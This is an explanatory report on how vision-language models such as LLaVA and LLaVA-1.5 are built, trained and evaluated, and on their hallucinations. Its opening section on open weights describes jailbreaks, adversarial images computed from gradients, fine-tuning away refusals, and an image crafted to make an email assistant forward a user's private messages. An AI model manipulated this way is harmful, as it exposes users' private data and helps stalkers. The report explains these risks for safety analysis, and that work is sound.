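# Visual instruction tuning and open-weight vision-language models: how they are built and what releasing them means for safety

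## What vision-language models are and what open weights give access to

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, someone can give it a scanned receipt and ask for the total. The common design has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, one for each small patch. A connector, a small trained layer, maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, which writes the answer. Since LLaVA appeared in 2023, many developers have trained the assembled system by visual instruction tuning, which uses examples that each contain an image, an instruction and the desired answer. Many also publish their systems as open-weight models, which anyone can run after downloading the trained parameters.

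### How a language model handles text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, "so long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". A program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. Chatbots generate every answer by repeating these steps.

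Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Nobody decides what the numbers in an embedding stand for. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* gives the example of Word2Vec, a 2013 Google system that typically learned 300 numbers for each word by improving at a prediction task, with the meaning emerging as a side effect.

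The embeddings then pass through many layers, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. Because the layers handle only vectors, they can also process vectors that don't come from the vocabulary, and VLMs depend on this. Such a vector will have a sensible effect if it resembles those the layers processed in training.

### Instruction tuning and safety training

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, since a likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate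 those answers. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from the contractors and from customers. Training on instructions paired with answers is called instruction tuning. Next, the contractors ranked alternative outputs. The team trained a second network to predict the rankings and adjusted the language model to produce answers that this network scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

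Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It uses the same tools, with example answers that decline or rankings that put a refusal above compliance. It changes how likely the model is to give a certain answer, but the model may retain what it learned from its original training text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that auditors use further training to search for dormant harmful abilities. Anyone else who can retrain the model can use the same method.

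### How CLIP learns from captions

Earlier vision systems learned to sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. CLIP, the OpenAI vision encoder that LLaVA's developers used, learned instead from captions, which cover whatever people write about. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained two networks from scratch, one that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a caption into a vector of the same length.

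Training runs in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of image and caption, of which only N are right, and the networks have to give the right combinations a higher similarity than the wrong ones. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. Write s(i,k) for the similarity of image i to caption k. The error for image i, in the form that Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, give for this family of methods, is then

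error(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption out of the batch, and τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences in similarity affect it. In a batch of four where the right caption scores 0.3 and the three wrong ones score 0.1 each, a τ of 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.71 and an error of about 0.34. Training adjusts both networks to push that probability towards 1, and does the same for picking the right image for each caption. The method is called contrastive because the networks learn much of what they know from the wrong pairs.

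The resulting image vectors are rich in information, but a language model cannot use them directly. CLIP learned to match images with the output of its own caption network, while the language model learned its embeddings in a separate training run. The two sets of vectors often differ in length, and the number at a given position in one is unrelated to the number at the same position in the other.

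*Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors occupy two completely separate regions of their shared space. The contrastive loss permits this because it only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to the others, and all the captions may be far away. According to *Mind the Gap*, the separation exists before any training, because each network with random weights already confines its output to a narrow cone, and contrastive training then preserves it. Researchers have since proposed other causes, but according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), there is still no mechanistic explanation. Developers can build VLMs without one if they train a connector to translate the image vectors for the language model.

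Connecting an existing image encoder to an existing language model takes far less computing power than training a VLM from scratch, which often requires hundreds or thousands of graphics processors, according to Bordes and colleagues. They contrast this with MiniGPT-4, a 2023 model whose developers trained only a single linear layer between the two existing models. Each vector that such a connector outputs is a visual token, which the language model processes alongside the word embeddings. The main round of training used about five million image-text pairs and took around ten hours on four processors. A second round, on carefully chosen instruction data, took 400 short steps. This approach requires a language model to build on, and Bordes and colleagues say that most of this work started because so many language models were already openly available.

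### Weights, gradients and fine-tuning

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters. Engineers also loosely call them weights, after the parameters that set the strength of the connections in the network. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters.

During training a computer works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

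new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Repeating this procedure over trillions of tokens produces the model. Fine-tuning resumes the same procedure on a finished model with new data, usually far less of it.

Attackers can also use gradients to manipulate models that take images. Holding the weights fixed, they can compute how the output would change if each pixel of the input became slightly lighter or darker, then alter the picture to make a chosen response more likely. Repeating this step many times produces an adversarial image, one designed to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Calculating the gradients exactly requires the weights.

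### What a person can do with each kind of model

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. They can download an open-weight model, and a fully open model also comes with its training data and code.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Yes, under the provider's rules and monitoring | Yes, privately | Yes, privately |
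| Inspect weights and internal values | No, though some services reveal output probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Compute gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning, and on its terms | Yes | Yes |
| Copy | No | Yes, though the licence may set conditions | Yes |
| Inspect training data and code | No | Usually not | Yes |

The columns simplify the differences in access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels. Among closed models, it separates Anthropic's Claude 4, which outside programs can send requests to, from OpenAI's GPT-5, which customers can also fine-tune. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, comes with data and code but has restrictions on use. The report also avoids the popular label "open source" for most downloadable models, including Meta's Llama series, because the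 developers withhold the training code and data and some of the licences are restrictive.

Security researchers describe the same differences as black-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, internal values and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune. A closed service gives the public black-box access, while an open-weight release gives everyone white-box access. Neither automatically includes the training data, a point *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes about white-box audits. A researcher can therefore examine every weight in an open-weight VLM and still not know which images it was trained on.

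Copying has the most lasting effect of the rows in the table. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies people have already saved stay in circulation. The provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once, whereas a corrected open-weight model, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes, helps only if the people who build on it install it. Many services also run separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, but whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to keep them.

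### Jailbreaks and the people who use them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Early jailbreaks relied on persuasion. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe users who told ChatGPT that they were studying the harms of language models and needed samples of what it should never say. Other jailbreaks are computed, and may look like gibberish or an ordinary photograph.

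Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies under a given attack. The rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. Carlini and colleagues ran a related test, in which an existing text attack could change up to 30 tokens and succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. It worked 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, whose developers had fine-tuned it against such output. A low rate like Vicuna's may only mean that nobody has yet searched well enough. When Carlini and colleagues built cases in which they knew that a successful input existed, the leading attacks of the day failed to find it.

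An attack built against one model can also succeed on another, which is called transfer. An attacker can therefore develop an input using white-box access to a downloaded model, then try it on a closed service, which requires only black-box access.

It also matters whether the attacker is the model's user or a third party. A malicious user runs the model to do harm. For example, a man might upload a photograph of his former partner outside her new home and ask the model to work out the address. A malicious third party targets a model that someone else runs. If a woman lets an AI assistant read and answer her email, a stranger could send her a picture altered to make the assistant forward her private messages to him. The stranger's task is harder in one respect, because his picture may have to look innocent, while the man with the photograph doesn't need to disguise his input.

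Open weights help these two people in different ways. The man with the photograph may no longer need a jailbreak, because he can download a model, fine-tune it until it stops refusing, and use it where no provider is watching. Only safeguards that survive retraining, if any exist, could hold him back. The stranger cannot retrain the woman's assistant, so its resistance to hostile inputs still matters. But if it runs on published weights, he can compute his picture on an identical copy and test it as often as he likes before sending it. If she uses a closed service, he has to hope that a picture computed on another model also works on hers. Researchers can also test the published weights and may find the flaw before he does, though her assistant will stay vulnerable until somebody updates it.

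The marginal risk of a release is how much any of this adds to what the two men could already do with existing tools. It varies from model to model and has to be established with evidence. This report is about what changes for safety when a developer publishes a vision-language model for anyone to download.

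## How LLaVA joined a vision encoder to a language model

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) came out in April 2023. Its developers, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University, trained a small connector between two existing networks, the CLIP vision encoder and Vicuna, a chatbot that another team had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, and the developers published the data, code and weights with it. Training took at most 14 hours in total on eight A100 graphics processors.

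The vision encoder and language model were easy to obtain, but suitable training examples were scarce. The web holds hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but a model trained only on these learns to write captions. In 2023, there were few examples of questions about pictures with full answers, partly because they take people a long time to write.

### Training data written without the pictures

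Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the examples. They used it as a text-only model, so it needed a text description of each picture. They chose photographs from COCO, a research collection in which people had already captioned every picture and drawn labelled boxes around the objects. GPT-4 received this information as text in place of the photograph. The prompt told it to "Answer all questions as you are seeing the image" and to ask only questions that it could answer with confidence.

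The team wrote a few examples by hand for GPT-4 to imitate, and added no other human writing. In one, the captions mention a red fire hydrant deep in snow. The dialogue starts with the hydrant's colour and ends with a long answer about the city's hard winter. In another, someone asks whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill, and the assistant replies that it can't tell from the photo but guesses cross-country.

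GPT-4 produced 158,000 examples for roughly 80,000 pictures: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that require reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT but found GPT-4's examples consistently better, for instance in spatial reasoning.

The paper shows one example in full. Five captions describe people trying to fit their luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. Twelve boxes mark three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars. Four numbers give each box's left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture's width and height. The SUV's box is 0.261, 0.101, 0.787, 0.626, so the vehicle stretches from about a quarter to about four fifths of the way across the picture.

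GPT-4 wrote three kinds of example from this text. The conversation has questions about what type of vehicle it is, where it is parked and what the people are doing. The description covers where the people, bags, bicycle and other cars are around the SUV. The reasoning question is about the challenges the people face, and the answer is that they must fit everything in without blocking the driver's view or making the passengers uncomfortable. The captions and boxes don't mention the driver's view. GPT-4 added it from general knowledge about packing a car, which Liu and colleagues wanted in the data.

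The description is less reliable. It counts two backpacks and two suitcases, but one backpack and one suitcase have almost identical boxes (0.755, 0.413, 0.846, 0.692 and 0.758, 0.413, 0.845, 0.690), so the annotators probably labelled one bag twice. It puts a backpack "near the left rear wheel", although no caption or box mentions a wheel or shows which way the SUV faces. It also puts one of the other cars behind the SUV to the left and two to the right, but all three boxes lie at or beyond the SUV's right-hand edge. The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-4 wrote this description or whether it is one of the handmade examples, in which case GPT-4 was imitating an example that presented guesses as facts.

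### From pixels to visual tokens

The architecture fits on one line:

H = W·Z, with Z = g(X)

The CLIP encoder, g, turns the image, X, into a grid of vectors, Z. The connector, W, is a single matrix that turns each vector in Z into a visual token of the same length as Vicuna's word embeddings. H is the list of these visual tokens.

This encoder accepts photographs reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. It cuts each photograph into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, three for every pixel, giving its red, green and blue values. The encoder's layers turn each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They also pass information between patches, so the vector for a piece of car door can also reflect the rest of the car.

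The 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna uses embeddings of 5,120 numbers, so W has 5,120 rows and 1,024 columns. Each of the 5,120 outputs is a weighted sum of the 1,024 inputs. W has 5,242,880 parameters, about 0.04% as many as the language model. LLaVA applies the same matrix to each of the 256 patches separately, so only the encoder and the language model can combine information from different parts of the picture.

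If the user asks what type of vehicle the picture shows, Vicuna receives 256 visual tokens and about ten word tokens, so nearly all of its input comes from the picture.

Other teams had built more elaborate connectors. DeepMind's Flamingo added new layers inside the language model, and Salesforce's BLIP-2 used a separate small network to condense the image. Liu and colleagues preferred a single matrix because they could retrain it quickly while they experimented with the data. They also tested which of the encoder's layers to take the vectors from. On a science exam described below, using the second-to-last layer scored 0.96 points higher than using the last. They suspect the last layer mainly represents the picture as a whole and loses some local detail.

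The small input size limits the detail the model can detect. In a square photograph 3,200 pixels across, a label 200 pixels wide shrinks to 14 pixels, the width of one patch, so any print on it is lost before the language model processes the image.

### What counts as an error in training

Training uses next-token prediction, as for any language model, with the image added to the input. Write the answer as tokens x₁ to x_L. The probability that the model produces exactly this answer is

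p(answer | image, instruction) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and the loss, the error that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that product:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the desired answer is "black SUV" followed by an end-of-turn marker, where each word and the marker count as one token. If the model gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.43 and the loss is 0.84.

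LLaVA's training loss is summed only over the answer and the marker that ends it. The model receives the image and the question as input but isn't trained to predict them, because the aim is for it to learn to answer questions and stop when the answer is complete. In a conversation with several turns, the loss includes every answer, and each turn is given the earlier ones as context. The image is placed at random before or after the first question.

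The loss measures how well the model predicts the answer GPT-4 wrote, without checking that answer against the photograph. If GPT-4 wrote that a backpack lies near the left rear wheel, the loss falls when the model learns to produce those words, whether or not the photograph shows a backpack there.

### Training the connector, then the language model

W starts out as random numbers, so Vicuna cannot yet interpret the visual tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained only W, using captioned images. They started from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and cut it to 595,000 while keeping a wide range of subjects. To do this, they counted the noun phrases in the captions and ignored those that occurred fewer than three times. Starting with the rarest remaining phrase, they added the captions that contained each one, or a random 100 if there were more than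 that. They then paired each image with one of eleven requests for a short description, such as "Describe the image concisely", and used the original caption as the answer.

Training still has to pass the error back through every layer of the language model to work out how W should change, but it updates only W. Since Vicuna's weights are fixed, W has to produce visual tokens that Vicuna can already use. Liu and colleagues compare this to training a visual tokenizer for a fixed language model. One pass through the data, in batches of 128, took about 4,600 steps and less than four hours.

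The instruction round used the 158,000 examples GPT-4 had written. The team trained both W and the language model, Vicuna, and kept the encoder frozen. Three passes through the data in batches of 32 took about 14,800 steps and less than ten hours. The step size was a hundred times smaller than in the caption round, so each update changed Vicuna's weights only slightly.

LLaVA got most of its knowledge from the two networks it started with, because fourteen hours of training is too short to teach a model much about the world. It named Elon Musk in a portrait and in a joke picture of him dressed as a dog, although Liu and colleagues say he appears in neither set of its training images. They suggest that CLIP's training data may have included him. LLaVA could also read text in pictures, which its training data rarely covered, and turn a hand-drawn sketch of a website into nearly working code.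 A developer who joins two networks this way may get abilities that nobody chose to train, along with any biases in either network, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Marks from a judge that reads captions

Open-ended answers are hard to mark automatically, so Liu and colleagues again used GPT-4. Their first test, LLaVA-Bench (COCO), has 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs. The pipeline that made the training data supplied three questions for each photograph, one of each kind. LLaVA answered each question from the photograph, and text-only GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from the captions and boxes. GPT-4 then received the question, the captions and boxes, and both answers, and marked each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LLaVA's score is its marks as a percentage of the reference's marks.

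| Instruction data used in training | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Descriptions and reasoning only | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| All 158,000 examples | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |

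The rise in score from 21.5 to 85.1 is the main evidence that visual instruction tuning works. A model trained on no conversations scored 81.5 on conversational questions, five points more than one trained only on conversations, so what it learned from long descriptions and reasoning evidently carried over to ordinary questions.

A score of 85.1 does not mean that 85% of the answers were right. GPT-4 used the same kind of COCO annotations to write the training examples, test questions and reference answers, and to grade the model's answers. A model that has learned to write like GPT-4 about COCO pictures probably has an advantage on this test. Some of the 63.6-point gain must also come from answering in full paragraphs.

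The in-the-wild version of LLaVA-Bench is further from the training data. It has 24 pictures, including memes, paintings and sketches, with 60 questions and detailed descriptions written by hand. LLaVA scored 67.3, against 38.1 for BLIP-2 and 19.1 for OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of Flamingo. Its scores ranged from 52.5 for detailed descriptions to 81.7 for complex reasoning. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little, and *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) warns that comparisons on this test might not be statistically significant. The 29-point gap between LLaVA and BLIP-2 is large enough to matter, but BLIP-2 had not been trained to follow such instructions and tended to reply with a short caption.

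When the team had GPT-4 mark one set of LLaVA's answers three times, the totals varied by only about 0.3 points. The marking was consistent, but it could still be wrong. GPT-4 can check whether an answer addresses the question, is coherent and avoids contradicting the captions or boxes, but it can't check anything the annotators left out. If LLaVA describes one of the suitcases by the SUV as blue, for example, GPT-4 has no colour to compare it with. Whether correct or invented, the colour adds to the answer's level of detail, which earns marks.

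Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *Woodpecker*. They argue that turning a picture into captions and boxes loses so much information that the marking may be inaccurate and biased. They instead gave the photographs to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and had it mark accuracy and detail separately. LLaVA scored 7.1 out of 10 for each on a small set of description tasks.

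The reference answers also have a weakness. Liu and colleagues treated them as an approximate upper bound because GPT-4 had the correct annotations. Within months, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reported scores above that bound, 109.5 and 110.1, on the reasoning questions for two later versions of LLaVA. The judge gave these models' answers higher marks than the reference answers, but it could not verify that they described the pictures more accurately than the annotations. Sun and colleagues also caution that automatic judges may favour long answers, while longer answers from these models tend to contain more invented details.

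All these figures date from the method's first months. *LLaVA-Critic* (October 2024), which trained a vision-language model as a judge, already classed LLaVA-Bench among the simpler tests.

### A science exam, partly solvable without pictures

ScienceQA's questions are multiple choice, so they can be scored without a judge. It has about 21,000 school-level questions, some with a picture, some with a text passage and some with neither. Liu and colleagues trained a separate version of LLaVA for twelve passes over the 12,726 training questions and tested it on 4,241 others. It answered 90.92% correctly, compared with 91.68% for the best earlier system and 88.40% for people.

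They then repeated the training without the caption round, and accuracy fell by 5.11 points to 85.81%, a loss of about 217 questions. This is the clearest evidence that training W on its own first helps, since each question has a fixed correct answer and the two versions were otherwise trained the same way. Using a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by only 1.08 points.

LLaVA's 90.92% on ScienceQA is weaker evidence of visual ability than one might expect. GPT-4, given two worked examples and no pictures, scored 82.69% overall and 70.75% on the questions that came with a picture, compared with LLaVA's 88.00% on those questions. *MMEvalPro* (2024) later tested models on ScienceQA's picture questions and two other benchmarks with the images removed, and found questions in all three that don't need the image.

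One such question asks whether a rocking chair is made of wood or silk. LLaVA, given the photograph, described the legs as wood and the seat and back as silk, and chose silk. GPT-4, without the photograph, chose wood because rocking chairs are usually wooden. Whenever the two disagreed, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 decide the final answer, again without the picture, and here it correctly chose wood. This method raised the score on the whole exam to 92.53%, a record at the time. Accuracy rose by about one point even on questions with pictures.

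### Strawberries, yogurt and the habit of answering yes

One picture in the in-the-wild test shows an open fridge containing a box of strawberries and three pots of yogurt. The large pot is plain, one small pot is blueberry-flavoured, and the person who described the picture could not identify the flavour of the other small pot. When asked whether the fridge contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt, LLaVA answered yes.

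Liu and colleagues attribute the error to LLaVA sometimes treating an image as a "bag of patches". Some visual tokens carry evidence of strawberries and others of yogurt. To answer correctly, the model has to determine whether both properties belong to the same object. If it only detects that both are present somewhere, it will answer yes. A label might have helped, but at 224 pixels the lettering on a small pot in a full fridge is probably illegible.

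In their follow-up paper, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) observe that LLaVA tends to answer yes to any yes-or-no question because its training data lacked such questions. This could be another explanation for its answer about the yogurt, which may have had little to do with the strawberries.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had measured LLaVA's habit of answering yes. They asked six questions about each of 500 COCO pictures, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and half the questions were about absent objects. LLaVA answered yes to between 95% and 99% of the questions, depending on how they chose the absent objects. Its accuracy was between 51% and 54%, and answering yes every time would have given 50%. But when Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 50 pictures,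 LLaVA answered yes only 48% to 61% of the time, and its accuracy was 73% to 86%. The two teams may have used different versions of LLaVA or different wording. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the strength of the habit is uncertain, and a single yes about yogurt is not enough to choose between the two explanations. Asking LLaVA about banana yogurt in the same fridge would help. The fridge contains no bananas to confuse it, so a yes would point to the habit.

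### How the training data can teach a model to invent

Researchers call it hallucination when a model describes something that isn't in the picture. In an example from Sun and colleagues, someone asks the gender of the person riding a motorcycle. The motorcycle is parked and has no rider, but LLaVA answers that the rider is a woman.

The loss formula shows how training can produce this. Suppose 100 training pictures show a dining table, and GPT-4's descriptions mention a wine glass in 70 of them. Suppose also that the visual tokens don't distinguish those 70 pictures from the other 30, either because GPT-4 was guessing or because the glasses are too small to register. The model then reaches the lowest possible loss by giving the wine glass a probability of 0.7 every time. When it later describes new dining tables, it will mention a wine glass in about seven out of ten, whatever is on them.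 Judged by the loss alone, the training has succeeded, because the model has learned how GPT-4 writes about dining tables.

Real models make the kind of errors this predicts. Li and colleagues counted the absent objects that LLaVA mentioned when describing COCO pictures. On average, 46% of them were among the ten most common objects in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, 56% were among the ten objects that most often accompany one. When the researchers asked for a short caption, 33% of LLaVA's captions contained an absent object. When they asked for a brief description instead, the share rose to 63%, and the average answer grew from 64 to 91 words. InstructBLIP, a VLM that learned mostly from existing datasets with short answers, stayed below 4% with both requests, but it wrote only about eight words, which leaves little room for mistakes.

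Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, estimate that 28% of the sentences in the instruction data GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA name an object that is not in the picture, 36% give a wrong relation between objects, and 34% give a wrong property such as a colour. The figures come from automatic detectors, which make errors of their own, so the true rates could be much higher or lower.

Yu and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence. They had several VLMs answer questions about each claim in the data and deleted the claims that the answers didn't support. Then they trained one copy of MiniGPT-4, a VLM with a similar design, on the original data and another on the cleaned data, and had both describe 500 new pictures. The share of sentences with an invented object fell from 35.0% to 19.6%, and in the same test with mPLUG-Owl it fell from 32.6% to 22.2%. They didn't run the comparison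 on LLaVA itself, and the cleaned text was slightly shorter, but drops of that size in two models make it hard to doubt that errors in the data contribute to invented objects.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, found wrong colours and positions in LLaVA's data, which GPT-4 had written without seeing the images. They had GPT-4V write 220,000 new examples with access to the photographs, then replaced the old data with GPT-4V's conversations when training LLaVA-1.5, the improved model from the follow-up paper. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 70.7 to 76.7 on the in-the-wild test but fell from 85.9 to 85.3 on the yes-or-no questions about absent objects. The answers became more useful by the judge's standard, but the model got no better at identifying which objects were present.

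The follow-up paper offers a possible reason. Liu and colleagues found that hallucination dropped considerably when they raised the input size to 448 by 448 pixels without changing the instruction data. They concluded that a model can tolerate a few false statements in its training data, but learns to hallucinate when too many answers contain details it cannot make out. By this account, even correct answers can teach a model to hallucinate. If GPT-4V correctly reports the name on a shop sign that is illegible at the model's resolution, the model learns to supply names for signs it cannot read.

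Developers can also show the model which objects are missing from a picture. *THRONE* (2024) used the COCO boxes that GPT-4 had worked from to add a list of objects to the start of LLaVA's training examples. The list gave a rough position for each object in the picture and marked others that often appear alongside them as "absent". Models trained this way invented fewer objects when they described pictures freely and did about as well as before on yes-or-no questions.

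Some of the objects LLaVA invents may originate before it writes a word. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a 2026 experiment on a photograph of a skateboarder with no bench in it. A simple classifier, trained to detect objects from LLaVA's internal values, gave a high probability of a bench at several image patches, and LLaVA then mentioned a bench in its answer. One picture doesn't show how often errors begin this way. When they do, correcting the wording of the training answers may not be enough, because the encoder that supplies the visual tokens stays frozen throughout LLaVA's training.

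## How the recipe changed from LLaVA-1.5 to the open models of 2026

Liu and colleagues, the same group that built LLaVA, released LLaVA-1.5 later in 2023. It kept LLaVA's three parts and two rounds of training but changed the instruction data, the connector, the input resolution and the size of the language model. The group made these changes one at a time and tested the model after each on GQA, MME and MM-Vet. GQA is a test with short answers, and MME has yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows. In MM-Vet, GPT-4 marks the answers for correctness and helpfulness.

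| Change, added to all those above it | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA with 7 billion parameters) | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Everyday questions with short answers (VQAv2) | 47.0 | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| A prompt that fixes the answer format | 46.8 | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |
| Two-layer connector | 47.3 | 1,355.2 | 27.8 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge or reading | 50.0 | 1,377.6 | 29.6 |
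| Questions about marked regions of a picture | 50.3 | 1,426.5 | 30.8 |
| Input of 336 by 336 pixels | 51.4 | 1,450.0 | 30.3 |
| GQA's own training questions | 62.0 | 1,469.2 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations (ShareGPT) | 62.0 | 1,510.7 | 31.1 |
| Language model with 13 billion parameters | 63.3 | 1,531.3 | 36.1 |

The first two changes account for 514 of the 722 points gained on MME. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, so LLaVA's habit of answering yes greatly lowers its score, and much of this gain may come from correcting that habit. Results on Li and colleagues' test of absent objects also suggest this. On the measure Liu and colleagues used, a model that always answers yes would score about 67, while LLaVA scored between 70 and 76 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored between 84 and 87.

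On MM-Vet, nearly half the gain came from the larger language model. The gain of more than ten points on GQA came from training on GQA's own images, so it is weak evidence of how well the model handles new ones. The size of each gain also depends on the order of the steps, because later changes have fewer errors left to correct.

The format prompt solved a problem with InstructBLIP. When shown a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car and asked "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail", InstructBLIP answered "yes". Its training data mixed one-word exam answers with long conversational ones, and the questions didn't indicate which kind was wanted. Liu and colleagues added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to the questions with short answers. LLaVA-1.5 then also followed format instructions that were not in its training data. When told to reply "Unanswerable" if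 a photograph lacked the necessary information, it got 67.8% of unanswerable questions right, up from 11.1% without the instruction.

The new connector replaces LLaVA's single matrix with two:

H = W₂·f(W₁·Z)

The function f treats positive and negative numbers differently. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The change modestly improved results on all three tests.

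The 40,000 ShareGPT conversations contain no pictures, but they are in many languages. Although all of LLaVA-1.5's picture instructions were in English, it outscored Qwen-VL-Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 63.6% to 56.7% on a set of picture questions in Chinese. Text-only data may also help preserve the language model's performance without images. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) argues that developers who retrain the language model need to mix in some of the kind of text it was originally trained on.

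### Cutting pictures into tiles

At 336 by 336 pixels, a picture gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 visual tokens, compared with LLaVA's 256. No openly available CLIP encoder accepted larger pictures, and adapting one usually takes further training on a large set of captioned images. Liu and colleagues avoided this training in an experimental version, LLaVA-1.5-HD, which cuts a picture into up to six tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, encodes each separately and reassembles the resulting vectors into one large grid. A special token marks the end of each row because the grid's shape now varies.

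Six tiles produce 1,536 visual tokens. The model also receives a shrunken copy of the whole picture, which adds 256. The copy helps because the encoder processes each tile separately. If a bus crosses a tile boundary, only the copy shows the whole bus. Adding the copy raised the MM-Vet score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.9 to 35.1.

The label that shrank to 14 pixels in the previous section's example is 28 pixels wide when the input is 448 by 448 pixels. *Image-to-Video Transfer Learning based on Image-Language Foundation Models* (2025) gives LLaVA-NeXT's input as 672 by 672, which makes the label 42 pixels wide. LLaVA-OneVision, the next model in the series, allows up to nine tiles, according to *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026). Its encoder, SigLIP, produces 729 vectors per tile, so with nine tiles and a copy of the whole image, every layer of the language model would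 have to process 7,290 visual tokens if the model kept them all.

Higher resolution mostly helps models read text in images. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a comparison that increased the encoder's input from 336 to 560 pixels while keeping the language model and training data the same. The average score rose from 56.2 to 61.1 on tests of text and documents, but only from 70.5 to 70.8 on general tests. Higher resolution also barely improved scores on the yes-or-no questions about absent objects. On the hardest version, LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.5 and the higher-resolution LLaVA-1.5-HD scored 85.0. The drop in hallucination that Liu and colleagues observed at 448 pixels therefore probably occurred mainly in longer descriptions.

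### Two other ways to connect the parts

BLIP-2 keeps the number of visual tokens small with a Q-Former, a network that contains 32 trained vectors called queries. Each query collects information from the whole picture by cross-attention:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ·vⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are vectors that trained matrices compute from patch j, and d is the length of q and kⱼ. The weights aⱼ add up to 1, and a patch gets a large weight if its kⱼ matches the query. The language model receives 32 visual tokens regardless of the picture's size.

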